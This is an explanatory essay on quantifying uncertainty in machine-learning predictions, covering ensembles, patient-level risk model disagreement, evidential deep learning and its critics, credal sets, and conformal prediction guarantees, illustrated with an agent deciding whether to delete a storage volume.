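These calculations assume that the company knows how uncertain it should be about each system. In practice, the spread from an ensemble is usually too narrow. Jiménez and colleagues trace this to several sources of error:

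- Training involves random choices, such as the starting values of the parameters. This is *procedural* uncertainty.
- Another sample of training data from the same source would have led to a different model. This is *data* uncertainty.
- All versions of a model may share a systematic error, or *bias*, for example because the training method favours smooth curves over jagged ones.
- The new cases may come from a different population than the training data.

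The networks in a deep ensemble differ only in the random choices made in training them, so their disagreement reflects only procedural uncertainty. Training each network on a different resampling of the data also captures some of the data uncertainty. Neither method can reveal a bias that all the networks share, because such a bias doesn't make their outputs differ.

Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated this on artificial data with a known true curve. The curve rose and fell steeply on the left, where the data had almost no noise, and was smooth on the right, where the data were noisy. An ensemble of ten networks failed to fit the curve on the left. Its aleatoric estimate there was too high because it counted the ensemble's own errors as noise, and its epistemic estimate was too low because the networks made similar predictions. A developer who trusted these estimates would have concluded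 that more data couldn't help on the left, where the model was wrong.

To find out how much the predictions really varied, Jiménez and colleagues trained 200 networks, using ten random starts on each of 20 fresh datasets. These networks' predictions varied more than the ensemble's. The researchers therefore advise people in safety-critical fields to treat an epistemic estimate as a lower bound, check for bias separately, and use several methods. For the storage agent, checking for bias could mean asking an engineer which kinds of volume never appeared in the training data. If the data included no disaster archives, ten versions of the agent might all give such an archive 0.999.

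### One patient, 59,400 estimates

*The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) measures how much one patient's estimate can depend on choices that patients and doctors never see. Its models predicted whether an ovarian tumour was malignant, to help doctors decide whom to refer to a specialist cancer surgeon. All the models used the same six facts, including the patient's age, the size of the tumour and the blood level of a substance called CA125. They were all tested on the same 100 real patients from a hospital in Leuven, Belgium.

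The study distinguishes three kinds of epistemic uncertainty. *Estimation uncertainty* arises because a different sample of patients from the same population would give a slightly different model. *Model uncertainty* arises because researchers can choose different statistical methods and settings, and here they tried 33 combinations. *Applicability uncertainty* concerns whether the data match the setting where doctors use the model. To represent it, the researchers used six combinations of ways to measure tumours and fill in missing blood results, and training data from patients at three hospitals, in Leuven, Malmö and Rome.

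Together these choices give 33 × 6 × 3, or 594, ways to build a model. The researchers used each one to train models on 100 random samples of patients, which made 59,400 models for each of three sample sizes. They didn't have enough real patients for the larger samples, so they generated artificial patients with similar characteristics.

For each patient they calculated a *95% range*, the distance between the estimates at the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. They also calculated the percentage of models that disagreed with the majority about whether the patient's risk was at least 10%, a common threshold for referral. This percentage can't exceed 50%. The table shows averages.

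| What varied | Training patients | AUROC | 95% range | Disagreement on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample only | 400 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 6% |
| Sample only | 2,000 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 2% |
| Sample only | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 1% |
| Everything | 400 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 12% |
| Everything | 2,000 | 0.93 | 0.41 | 11% |
| Everything | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 11% |

A researcher who used one method, one hospital and 10,000 patients would conclude that each patient's risk was known to within a few percentage points. With all the choices included, the 95% range was 39 percentage points wide on average, for example from 5% to 44%. The width varied from about 5 points for some patients to almost 100 for others. More training data hardly narrowed the ranges, because it reduces only the estimation uncertainty. The average AUROC did not reflect how wide the ranges were or how much they differed between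 patients.

But the 59,400 models weren't equally good. With 10,000 training patients, their AUROCs ranged from 0.83 to 0.98. Some models split each measurement into just "high" and "low", which Barreñada and colleagues list as a practice experts discourage. One of the three ways of filling in missing blood results used the patient's diagnosis, which a doctor doesn't have when making a prediction. The hospitals also differed in the share of tumours that were malignant, from 23% in Malmö to 50% in Rome, so a doctor in Leuven has good reason to prefer a model trained on local patients.

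A careful doctor could therefore rule out many of the models, and the range would shrink but not disappear. With 10,000 training patients, changing only the statistical method and its settings still gave an average range of 0.18 and 5% disagreement. Barreñada and colleagues believe they underestimated the full uncertainty, partly because all the models used the same six facts.

Lenders face similar disagreements between models. Cavus (2026), in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, used nine sets of credit data and kept the models whose AUROC was within 5% of the best. Such models can give the same applicant opposite decisions. Recalibrating them reduced the disagreement when their scores were badly calibrated, but could increase it when the scores were already well calibrated, especially if there were few cases to recalibrate on. Cavus also warns that someone who wants a particular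 outcome could pick a model that produces it and still pass any test of overall accuracy. An engineer who needs disk space could likewise pick the version of an agent that approves the deletion.

### Is a good policy good for the patient?

Barreñada and colleagues argue that using such a model as a policy is still justified if decisions based on it lead to better results across all patients, even if an equally useful model would recommend the opposite for some of them.

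They measure usefulness on a scale where a perfect model scores 1, and the better of two simple policies, referring everyone or referring no one, scores 0. With 10,000 training patients, the median model scored 0.18. In the test group, 49 of the 100 patients had cancer, so referring everyone would mean 51 unnecessary referrals. A score of 0.18 is equivalent to avoiding nine of those referrals without missing any cancers.

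The argument works for a patient who knows only that they belong to this group, because their prospects are better if the doctor follows the median model instead of referring everyone. But someone has to have measured how useful the particular model is, since some of the 59,400 models did much worse than referring everyone.

The argument is much weaker for a patient who learns that good models disagree about their case. The policy's benefit may come entirely from patients the models agree on. If so, that benefit gives this patient no reason to prefer one model's recommendation to another's.

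The doctor can do better than follow a single model, for example by averaging the estimates. Suppose 80% of the models put a patient's risk at 4% and the other 20% put it at 45%. Most of the estimates are below the 10% threshold, but the average is 12.2%, so the doctor should refer the patient. Going with the majority gives the wrong answer because it ignores how far each estimate is from the threshold. However, the average is only as good as its weights, and nobody chose the 594 variations so that their proportions would reflect how plausible they are.

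A better option is to look at earlier patients on whom the models disagreed in the same way. If 15% of them had cancer, the doctor should refer this patient, whichever model is right. The disagreement is one more fact about the patient, and it places them in a smaller and more relevant reference class. This only works if the hospital has kept the predictions of more than one model and has enough such patients to estimate their cancer rate.

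## Can a model report how much evidence stands behind its output?

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes compared two urns, one containing black and white balls in equal numbers and the other in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half in both cases, but we have much more evidence about the first urn. Keynes called the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability its *weight*. New relevant evidence always increases the weight, whether it raises or lowers the probability.

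Keynes was unsure how weight should affect a decision. If 99.9% is the right probability and the decision to delete a single volume has to be made now, weight makes no difference, and neither does a spread of estimates. But if the decision can wait, ten more inspections could greatly change a probability based on five similar volumes, though they would hardly change one based on 100,000. A low weight is also a reason to doubt the 99.9%, since five volumes can't establish such a figure. It would therefore help if a model could report the weight along with the probability.

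### Belief, disbelief and uncommitted mass

The probabilities of "unused" and "in use" must add up to 1, even if nobody knows anything about the volume. Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed *belief functions* in the 1960s and 1970s to remove this restriction. A belief function divides a total mass of 1 among sets of answers instead of single answers. Suppose 0.7 goes to "unused", 0.1 to "in use", and 0.2 to the set containing both, because some of the evidence favours neither answer. The *belief* that the volume is unused is then 0.7. Its *plausibility* is 0.9, which is all the mass that doesn't count against it.

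*Subjective logic*, which Audun Jøsang set out in a 2016 book, uses three numbers of this kind: belief, disbelief and uncommitted mass. If r similar cases support a claim and s contradict it, subjective logic sets the belief to r/(r + s + 2), the disbelief to s/(r + s + 2) and the uncommitted mass to 2/(r + s + 2). Seven cases for and one against give the 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 above. With no cases, all the mass is uncommitted.

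A decision-maker who needs a single probability can divide the uncommitted mass according to a base rate, the probability before any evidence about this case. With a base rate of 0.5, the probability that the volume is unused is 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.8. With a base rate of 0.999, it is about 0.9. Someone still has to choose a reference class for the base rate, and the choice matters most when there is little evidence.

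### How evidential deep learning works

In 2018, Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir proposed training a neural network to output these quantities itself, a method called *evidential deep learning*. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) traces the method's training objective to subjective logic and the work of Dempster and Shafer. For a question with K possible answers, it works as follows:

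1. The network outputs an amount of evidence for each answer. Each amount is zero or more, and stands for a number of similar cases that had this answer.
2. Adding one to each amount gives the parameters of a *Dirichlet distribution*, a standard second-order distribution over the probabilities of K answers. If every parameter is 1, all combinations of probabilities are equally likely.
3. Let S be the sum of the parameters. The probability of an answer is its parameter divided by S, and the uncommitted mass is K/S.

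Suppose the possible answers for a volume are "unused", "in use" and "on standby". The table compares two outputs that give the same probabilities.

| | Little evidence | More evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the three answers | 7, 0, 0 | 79, 9, 9 |
| Dirichlet parameters | 8, 1, 1 | 80, 10, 10 |
| Sum S | 10 | 100 |
| Probability of "unused" | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Uncommitted mass | 0.3 | 0.03 |
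| Probability of "unused" after one more similar volume turns out to be in use | 0.73 | 0.79 |

The uncommitted mass shows which of the two probabilities is likely to change with more evidence.

The method also takes less compute than an ensemble, because it needs only one network and one run. It has done well at recognising inputs unlike the training data. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues note in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) that many researchers consider it state of the art for such tasks, and that developers increasingly use it where safety matters.

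### Why the labels can't teach it

The network learns from labelled examples, such as a description of a volume with the label "unused". The label gives the answer but not how much evidence there was for it, so the amount of evidence the network reports must come from something other than the labels.

Sensoy and colleagues trained their network with a *loss*, a penalty that training tries to make as small as possible. Their loss draws probabilities from the network's Dirichlet distribution and takes the average squared difference between them and the label. Suppose that, among volumes with a certain description, 80% are unused, 10% are in use and 10% are on standby. If the network gets these probabilities right, its average loss is

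0.34 × (1 + 1/(S + 1)).

The loss is 0.371 for the parameters (8, 1, 1) and 0.343 for (80, 10, 10). It keeps falling as S grows, so the network can always lower it by reporting more evidence, whether it has learned from ten such volumes or ten million.

To prevent this, developers add a *regulariser*, a second penalty that grows as the Dirichlet distribution moves away from the one with no evidence. A number λ, which the developer chooses, sets its strength. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out where the two penalties balance. For a widely used version of the loss, which replaces the squared difference with a logarithm, the best parameter for each answer is

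1 + (true probability of the answer)/λ.

Since the true probabilities add up to 1, the total evidence is 1/λ for every input. The network should report ten cases' worth of evidence when λ is 0.1 and 100 when λ is 0.01, however many examples it was trained on. Shen and colleagues prove that other common versions of the loss also have a fixed target that doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, although the target for the squared-error version has no simple formula.

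This could change whether the agent deletes the storage volume. Suppose there are only two answers, "unused" and "in use", and every quiet volume in the training data was unused. If training reaches the balance point, the network gives the next quiet volume a probability of (1/λ + 1)/(1/λ + 2) of being unused. With λ at 0.01 this is 0.990, which is below the action threshold of about 0.999, so the agent leaves the volume alone. If the developer lowers λ to 0.0005 without adding any training data, the probability rises to 0.9995 and the agent deletes the volume.

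If the evidence were a real count n, the same formula would be sensible. It would give an error rate of 1/(n + 2), the same as the company's average estimate after n clean deletions. But the network uses 1/λ in place of n.

Shen and colleagues also tested this on real data. As they trained networks on more examples, accuracy improved, but the reported epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. The reported aleatoric uncertainty, which should depend only on chance in the world, changed with λ.

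### What the critics dispute among themselves

The theoretical criticism began in 2022 with Viktor Bengs, Eyke Hüllermeier and Willem Waegeman. They required the reported epistemic uncertainty to fall as the training data grow and to disappear with unlimited data. They argued that the method fails at every strength of the regulariser. Without one, the network reports unlimited evidence from the start. If the regulariser is too strong, the uncertainty never disappears, and if it is too weak, the uncertainty doesn't fall as it should.

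According to Shen and colleagues, the proofs of the claims about strong and weak regularisers set the entropy of a distribution concentrated on a single point to zero, when it should be minus infinity. Once this error is corrected, the claim about weak regularisers no longer holds. The claim about strong ones still holds and is more damaging, because Shen and colleagues prove that the uncertainty never disappears at any regularisation strength above zero. The two groups therefore disagree about the proofs, but both conclude that the reported uncertainty is unreliable.

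In 2023 Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman went further, arguing that although the Brier score rewards a model for stating its true probabilities, virtually no scoring rule can do the same for second-order distributions. Shen and colleagues reply that this result is limited because it covers only rules that score the distribution against observed labels. A developer who can build a suitable target distribution by other means can train the network to match it.

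One possible target is the *reference distribution* that Jürgens and colleagues define. It consists of the probabilities that many ordinary networks would give for one case if each were trained on a fresh training set of the same size. The spread of these probabilities shows how much the prediction depends on which data happened to be available, and they argue that a network's reported uncertainty should ideally match this spread.

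The researchers tested this on artificial data, where fresh training sets are easy to generate. The true probability followed a simple curve between 0.5 and 0.9, and each training set had 100, 500 or 1,000 points. They drew 100 training sets to estimate the reference distribution and compared it with the output of evidential networks.

Without a regulariser, networks trained with Sensoy's kind of loss gave estimates of almost no epistemic uncertainty, and their evidence values were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. Another kind of loss scores only the average probability, so (8, 1, 1) and (80, 10, 10) get the same score. With that loss, the evidence values differed widely between runs on the same data. A regulariser made the results more stable, but the estimated uncertainty was still far from the reference at every regularisation strength tested.

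Jürgens and colleagues describe the regulariser as setting an "uncertainty budget". The developer's choice of λ fixes the total uncertainty over all the training cases, and the network only distributes it among them. Their theorem is fairly weak, since it shows only that the output must differ from the reference for some values of λ and some inputs. The formula from Shen and colleagues gives a more general reason for the mismatch, which is that the network's target doesn't narrow with more data as the reference distribution does.

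A version of the method that predicts quantities instead of classes has a similar problem. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022) show in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* that, whatever the data are, the network can keep reducing its loss by lowering one of its evidence outputs towards zero and adjusting another output to compensate.

Meinert and colleagues then asked why the method gives reasonable results anyway. They trained 50 networks on 1,000 points scattered around a curve, with random noise of standard deviation 3 everywhere. The networks' estimate of this noise peaked at about 0.7. The networks' evidence output mostly reflected how quickly they had learned to fit each region early in training. Regions that were hard to fit received little evidence, which often makes sense, but the evidence values are not counts of observations.

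The critics aren't all independent. Jürgens's co-authors include Meinert and all three researchers who wrote the 2022 criticism. Shen's separate group rejected some of the others' proofs but reached the same conclusion, which makes that conclusion more credible. Hoarau reports that evidential deep learning is generally considered unsuitable for properly estimating epistemic uncertainty.

### The case for using it anyway

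Meinert and colleagues partly defend the method, arguing that the exact uncertainty value matters less when the only consequence of a high value is that a person takes over. A method that only ranks cases is still highly valuable then. Jürgens and colleagues similarly suggest that the method does well at recognising unfamiliar inputs because that task requires only a ranking.

Later users of the method have made the same argument. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which estimates the relevance of search results from users' clicks, accepts that in theory its training won't produce the right amount of uncertainty. It relies on a regulariser and early stopping, which keep the network from becoming certain and can leave a useful proxy for uncertainty. The theorem describes the end of training, so this works around it, but the reported evidence then depends on when the developer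 stopped.

A proxy could be enough to choose which volumes an engineer should inspect first, but it can't show whether an agent has seen the equivalent of 3,000 similar volumes or 30. The company would still need thousands of its own past cases to turn the reported evidence into an error rate.

Other researchers have tried to repair the method. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) and *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) reformulate it in Bayesian terms. Shen and colleagues suggest training many ordinary networks on random subsets of the data, then training a single network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. In their tests, a network trained this way gave lower uncertainty estimates when it had more data, and was among the best at recognising unfamiliar images and its own errors. The drawback is the extra computation needed to train all the other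 networks first.

Another repair bases the evidence on how many training examples lie near the new case. The Posterior Network method did this in 2020, and *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) returns to the idea. Shen and colleagues found no clear benefit from the earlier versions. They point out that estimates of how densely examples are packed become unreliable when each example has even a moderate number of features.

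### Credal sets and the worst-case rule

A belief function gives a range of probabilities. With the parameters (8, 1, 1), the belief in "unused" is 0.7 and the uncommitted mass is 0.3, so the probability could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1. With (80, 10, 10), the range is only 0.79 to 0.82. A *credal set* expresses ignorance in the same way, as a set of probability distributions that are all compatible with the evidence and aren't ranked by likelihood.

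The usual way to act on a credal set is the *worst-case rule*. It scores each action by its lowest expected value across the distributions in the set and selects the action with the highest score. Suppose the evidence shows only that the probability of a volume being unused is between 0.998 and 0.9999. The table uses the usual stakes of $100 and $100,000 and the $5 inspection that always gives the right answer.

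| Action | Expected value at 0.998 | Expected value at 0.9999 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | −$100.20 | $89.99 | −$100.20 |
| Inspect, then delete if unused | $94.80 | $94.99 | $94.80 |
| Leave the volume alone | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The rule recommends inspecting the volume, or leaving it alone if no inspection is available. When the only options are to delete the volume or leave it alone, the rule amounts to comparing the lowest probability in the set with the action threshold. The weight of evidence can therefore affect even a single decision. Two volumes may both have a best estimate of 0.9995, but if the set for one extends down to 0.998, the rule permits deleting only the other.

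One less cautious rule, *E-admissibility*, permits any action that is best under at least one distribution in the set. Without an inspection, it would permit both deleting this volume and keeping it, so it doesn't settle the question. The worst-case rule always gives an answer, but it doesn't account for how plausible the worst case is. If the set is very wide, the rule can forbid an action because of a distribution that hardly anyone believes in.

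The main argument for the rule is a guarantee that Simeone proves. If the company takes the observed frequency among past cases as the truth, the real expected value of an action is lower than the estimate about half the time in large samples. Suppose instead that it builds a credal set from the data by a method that captures the true distribution with a probability of at least 95%. The proof is short:

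1. In at least 95% of possible datasets, the true distribution is in the set.
2. When it is, the worst case is a minimum over distributions that include the true one. The true expected value of the chosen action therefore can't be lower than the worst case.
3. So the chance that the worst-case figure overstates the true expected value is at most 5%.

The company gets a lower bound on the expected value that holds with the same confidence as the set. If the worst case for deleting is an average gain of $50, the company can be 95% confident that such deletions gain at least $50 on average, though any one of them may still destroy live data. In the other 5% of datasets, the true average can fall below the bound by any amount. At these stakes, deletions gain about $50 each on average if the error rate is 0.05%, but lose about $900 each if it is 1%.

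How much data this requires depends on the shape of the set. Simeone gives a simple formula that works for any distribution. With two possible answers, n past cases and 95% confidence, the set extends √(2.19/n) on either side of the observed frequency. Even if every past volume was unused, the company would need about 2.2 million of them for the whole set to be above the action threshold. The rule of three requires only about 3,000, because it uses the fact that none of the past volumes was in use. Simeone notes that measuring the distance between distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead gives the least cautious sets that still keep such a guarantee in large samples.

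### Counting similar cases

Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, use this divergence to build credal sets from evidence that they count instead of asking a network to report it. Their method takes a network that has already been trained and adds four steps:

1. Pass the new case through the network and record its *embedding*, the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final answer.
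2. Find the 200 training cases with the most similar embeddings, and give each a weight between 0 and 1 according to how similar it is.
3. Add up the weights for each answer. The total is the evidence, and each answer's share of it is its estimated probability.
4. Form a credal set from all distributions that explain these cases nearly as well as the estimate does. A plausibility level α sets how nearly. At 0.05, a distribution stays in the set if it makes the observed answers at least 5% as likely as the estimate makes them.

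The result is a set of all distributions within a certain radius of the estimate, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The radius is

ln(1/α) / evidence.

When α is 0.05, this is about 3 divided by the amount of evidence, which gives 0.3 for ten cases and 0.003 for 1,000. If the estimated probability is 0.8, the set runs from about 0.42 to 0.98 with ten cases and from about 0.77 to 0.83 with 1,000.

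If all n similar cases had the same answer, error rates up to about 3/n are still consistent with the data, by the rule of three. The number of similar cases is a measure of evidence that grows as data are added and is smaller for unfamiliar inputs, unlike the evidence an evidential network outputs.

Löhr and colleagues tested this with a network that classifies images of blood cells. They showed it other kinds of images and measured how often an unfamiliar image got a higher epistemic uncertainty than a familiar one. For images of the retina, this happened 99.5% of the time with their method. With six other ways of building credal sets, it happened between 6% and 34% of the time, so those methods usually assigned higher uncertainty to blood cells than to retinas. Most of these methods build their sets from disagreement between networks, and networks can agree about an image unlike any they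 were trained on. When the researchers corrupted the blood-cell images, the sets from their own method grew as accuracy fell, while the other methods' sets hardly grew.

### What the caution costs

Löhr and colleagues turn these sets into decisions by combining the worst-case rule with conditional value-at-risk, the average over the worst outcomes. They tested this on simulated hospital patients who were healthy, had flu or had sepsis. A doctor could send each patient home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care. The simulation assigned a loss of 20 to sending home a patient with sepsis and a loss of 8 to admitting a healthy one. Some sepsis patients had an unusual form of the illness, and the training data included only about six of them.

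| Policy | Average cost | Average cost of the worst cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, lowest expected cost | 1.63 | 10.2 |
| Löhr and colleagues' method | 1.97 | 6.7 |
| Intensive care for everyone | 5.80 | 8.0 |

The method reduced the cost of the worst cases by about a third and raised the average cost by about a fifth. It did better than admitting everyone on both measures. Applying the same cautious rule to the ordinary network's probabilities, or to credal sets from an ensemble, also reduced the cost of the worst cases, but these versions admitted nearly every patient, at about three times the average cost. Counting similar cases helped most when there were few of them. With 30 unusual sepsis patients in the training data instead of six, the ordinary network's worst-case cost fell to 7.4, and the ensemble version did slightly better than Löhr and colleagues' method.

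In a second test, an agent planned a car's route from recorded data. The short route crossed three hazardous squares, each with a 10% chance of a crash, so about 27% of drives along it ended in a crash. The short route earned 20.4 points on average, while a long detour without hazards earned 14. The cautious agent always took the detour and never crashed. Another agent also tried to avoid the worst outcomes, but it treated the observed crash rates as the true ones. It therefore treated a square as perfectly safe after a single crossing without a crash, and it drove into the hazards as long as the data contained no crash there.

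The cautious agent gave up almost a third of the points for this, and it kept taking the detour even when it had enough data to estimate the crash rate well. By then it was avoiding a known risk, which is reasonable only for someone who cares more about bad outcomes than about the average outcome.

Worst-case risk estimates also add up over a long task. Each ordinary square had 1,000 crash-free observations, which still allowed a crash probability of up to 0.19%. Over the 25 squares of the detour, the worst-case risk was 4.6%, although the true risk was zero. An agent with hundreds of steps could reject every plan, however safe each step was.

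The choice of α matters just as much. The 0.05 used here is only an illustration; Löhr and colleagues used 0.15 for the driving test and 0.95 for the patients. The method as tested looks at 200 similar cases, so the evidence can't exceed 200. Even if all 200 storage volumes were unused, at an α of 0.05 the set would extend down to 0.985, and the agent could never delete a volume unchecked. At an α of 0.95 the set would extend down only to 0.9997, and the agent could delete the volume.

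The second set is far too narrow for this purpose. It rules out an error rate of one in 200, yet at that rate a run of 200 volumes would still be free of errors 37% of the time. A developer can make the set as narrow as they like by raising α, much as they could with an evidential network by lowering λ. Unlike λ, α has a fixed meaning, so an engineer can see what a value of 0.95 leaves out.

Löhr and colleagues leave open whether their sets have a formal guarantee. Simeone's theorem applies to sets that contain the true distribution with a known probability, and nobody has shown that sets built from similar embeddings do. The count also depends on which cases the network maps to similar embeddings. If the network's only input is traffic, the method would count 200 abandoned test volumes as strong evidence that a disaster archive with the same traffic is unused.

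## Do statistical guarantees cover the case at hand?

*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed in the 1990s, turns any model's output into a prediction set that contains the truth with a probability the user chooses. This formal guarantee, which credal sets built from similar cases so far lack, holds however good or bad the model is. But an engineer who wants to delete one storage volume needs to know what that probability refers to.

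### How to build the set

Suppose the company accepts an error level of 5%, so it wants sets that contain the truth at least 95% of the time. It has 99 past volumes that the agent didn't train on and that engineers have inspected. The simplest version of the method, *split conformal prediction*, has four steps:

1. Give each past volume a score for how badly the agent did on it, such as 1 minus the probability the agent gave to the true answer. If the agent gave "unused" 0.97 and the volume was unused, the score is 0.03.
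2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 95th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.60.
3. For the new volume, work out the score that each possible answer would have if it were true.
4. Put every answer with a score of 0.60 or less in the set.

The set then contains every answer the agent gives a probability of at least 0.40. If the agent gives "unused" 0.98, the set contains only "unused". If it gives "unused" 0.55 and "in use" 0.45, the set contains both.

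The method works if the new volume is *exchangeable* with the old ones, which means that the 100 volumes were equally likely to arrive in any order. Deliu and Liseo (2025) explain in *The Interplay Between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* that the new volume's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set misses the truth only if the rank is 96 or higher, which has a 5% probability.

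This guarantee holds even for a poor agent. Its past scores are high, so the threshold is high too, and most prediction sets contain both answers. A more sophisticated method would still have the limits of conformal prediction. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) shows that any method with this guarantee for all exchangeable data is a form of conformal prediction.

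With n past cases and an error level of α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, when the scores are sorted from smallest to largest. For 99 cases and an error level of 1%, that is the 99th score, the largest. At any lower error level, the formula requires a 100th score, which doesn't exist. The threshold is then infinite, as Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) note in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, and every prediction set contains every possible answer. The company needs at least 1/α − 1 past cases to exclude any answer.

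When a $5 inspection is available, the agent should delete a volume unchecked only if the error rate is below one in 20,000. A prediction set with that error level needs at least 19,999 past cases before it can exclude "in use". With exactly that many, the threshold is the largest score among them, so one confident mistake can raise it sharply. If the agent gave the true answer a probability of 0.001 on one past volume, the threshold is at least 0.999. The set for a new volume would then include "in use" even if the agent were 99.9% confident in "unused".

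### One unlucky calibration

The guarantee averages over new cases and over all the samples of past cases that the company might have drawn. A company usually calibrates only once, and its sample may by chance be unrepresentative.

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, make this objection to medical uses of conformal prediction. They trained a model to recognise nine types of tissue in images of the colon, then calibrated it many times on small samples, aiming for prediction sets that contain the truth 90% of the time. With 10 images per calibration, 19% of the calibrations produced sets that contained the truth less than 85% of the time. This shortfall disappeared only with samples of 200. The average over all the calibrations was above 90%, as the theory requires, but a hospital that calibrates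 only once may get a result well below that average.

The theory also predicts the 19% quite well. With 10 cases and a 90% target, the threshold is the largest score. Coverage falls below 85% if all ten scores come from the lowest 85% of the distribution. The probability of this is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. For the company's 99 volumes and 95% target, a similar calculation gives a 2.5% chance that coverage is below 90%.

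With 19,999 volumes, the chance that the true error rate exceeds 0.00005 is about 37%. The company needs about 60,000 volumes to be 95% sure that the rate is no higher than that, the same number as under the rule of three. Kladny and colleagues accept that a guarantee for a single calibration exists, but point out that it is useful only with large samples.

### Average coverage and coverage for one case

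Even perfect calibration gives only *marginal* coverage, which is how often the prediction set contains the truth on average over all new cases. *Conditional* coverage is how often it does so for cases with particular features. Suppose the sets always contain the truth for 90% of volumes but do so only half the time for the other 10%, which belong to the disaster-recovery team. Marginal coverage is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 95%, while coverage for the disaster-recovery team's volumes is 50%.

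Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The doctor's intervals could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right more than 95% of the time for older patients. A young patient therefore can't rely on the 95% figure for their own interval.

*Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction*, from January 2026, analyses a method that sometimes returns an empty set at random. With a 95% target, the method could return an empty set 4% of the time and a set with about 99% coverage the rest of the time. Its marginal coverage would be 95%, but anyone who received an empty set would know that it was wrong.

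The 95% is therefore a property of the method before anyone has seen the set. Deliu and Liseo contrast it with a Bayesian interval, whose 95% takes the observed data into account but can be very inaccurate if the model is wrong.

### Why no method can cover every case

Vovk, and separately Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage for every case without assumptions about the data. Tibshirani and colleagues give a short proof, which applies to the storage volume as follows.

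Suppose a method guarantees 95% coverage for each volume, whatever the data are like, and the agent measures traffic so finely that no two volumes have the same figure.

1. Imagine a second world that differs from the real one in a single respect. Volumes with exactly the new volume's traffic are unused or in use at random, with equal probability.
2. No past volume has exactly this traffic, so the past data look the same in both worlds. The method must therefore treat the new volume in the same way in both.
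3. In the second world, the answer is a coin toss. To contain it 95% of the time, the set must include 1.9 of the two answers on average, so it must include both at least 90% of the time.
4. The method must do the same in the real world, even if every quiet volume there is unused.

Such a method does no better than one that ignores the data and returns every possible answer 95% of the time and none the rest of the time. If the answer is a number with no upper or lower limit, the average length of the interval is infinite.

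The second world is odd because volumes with almost identical traffic have completely different risks. Assuming that similar cases have similar risks rules it out, and the theorem then no longer applies. This assumption is reasonable for blood pressure but less so for computer systems, where a volume called "prod-2" may hold live data and one called "prod-3" may be empty.

A weaker guarantee helps less than one might hope. Barber and colleagues consider requiring 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. A developer can achieve this by aiming for 99.5% coverage overall, because even if all the errors fell in one such group, its error rate would be at most 5%. Barber and colleagues prove that when the groups can be any set of cases, no method does essentially better. To get an error rate of at most 0.001 in every group with at least 1% of the volumes, the company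 would have to aim for 0.00001 overall, which takes at least 99,999 past cases.

The company can do better if it names the groups in advance and calibrates separately in each. For the disaster-recovery team, an error level of 0.001 requires at least 999 past volumes from that team. As with multicalibration, this protects only the groups the company named. Barber and colleagues also consider groups of cases that lie close together, such as patients with similar characteristics. A useful guarantee for all such groups is possible if there are few characteristics and many past cases. When characteristics outnumber past cases by more than about two to one, a slightly stronger form of this guarantee is again no better than the crude approach.

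### How bad the exceptions can be

Even without conditional coverage, a marginal guarantee limits how many cases can have poor coverage. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) shows that if the overall error level is α, at most a share δ of cases can have an error rate above α/δ. Otherwise, those cases alone would push the average error rate above α.

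With an error level of 5%, at most 10% of cases can have coverage below 50%, so the disaster-recovery example is about as bad as it could be for a group of that size. With an error level of 0.00005, at most 5% of volumes can have an error rate above 0.001. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the bound becomes uninformative when δ is as small as α. At the 5% level, one case in twenty could still have no coverage, and we can't tell from the bound which cases those are.

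Colombo gives a tighter bound for methods whose coverage varies little between cases. On four public datasets, the estimated variance of coverage was mostly about 0.01. If that estimate is right, at least 90% of cases have coverage of about 65% or more, compared with the 50% guaranteed by the looser bound. But Colombo estimates each case's coverage from its nearest neighbours, so one disaster archive surrounded by abandoned volumes would hardly affect the estimated variance.

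*Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) looks for cases where coverage departs from the target by training a second model to predict, from a case's features, whether the set will contain the truth. If coverage is the same everywhere, no model can beat a constant prediction equal to the target, so a model that does beat it on fresh data is evidence that coverage varies. In one of the paper's examples, coverage differed from the target by an estimated 7.6 percentage points on average, and the method tends to underestimate this gap. The method also needs enough errors to learn from, and at an error level of 0.00005, 100,000 volumes would provide only about five.

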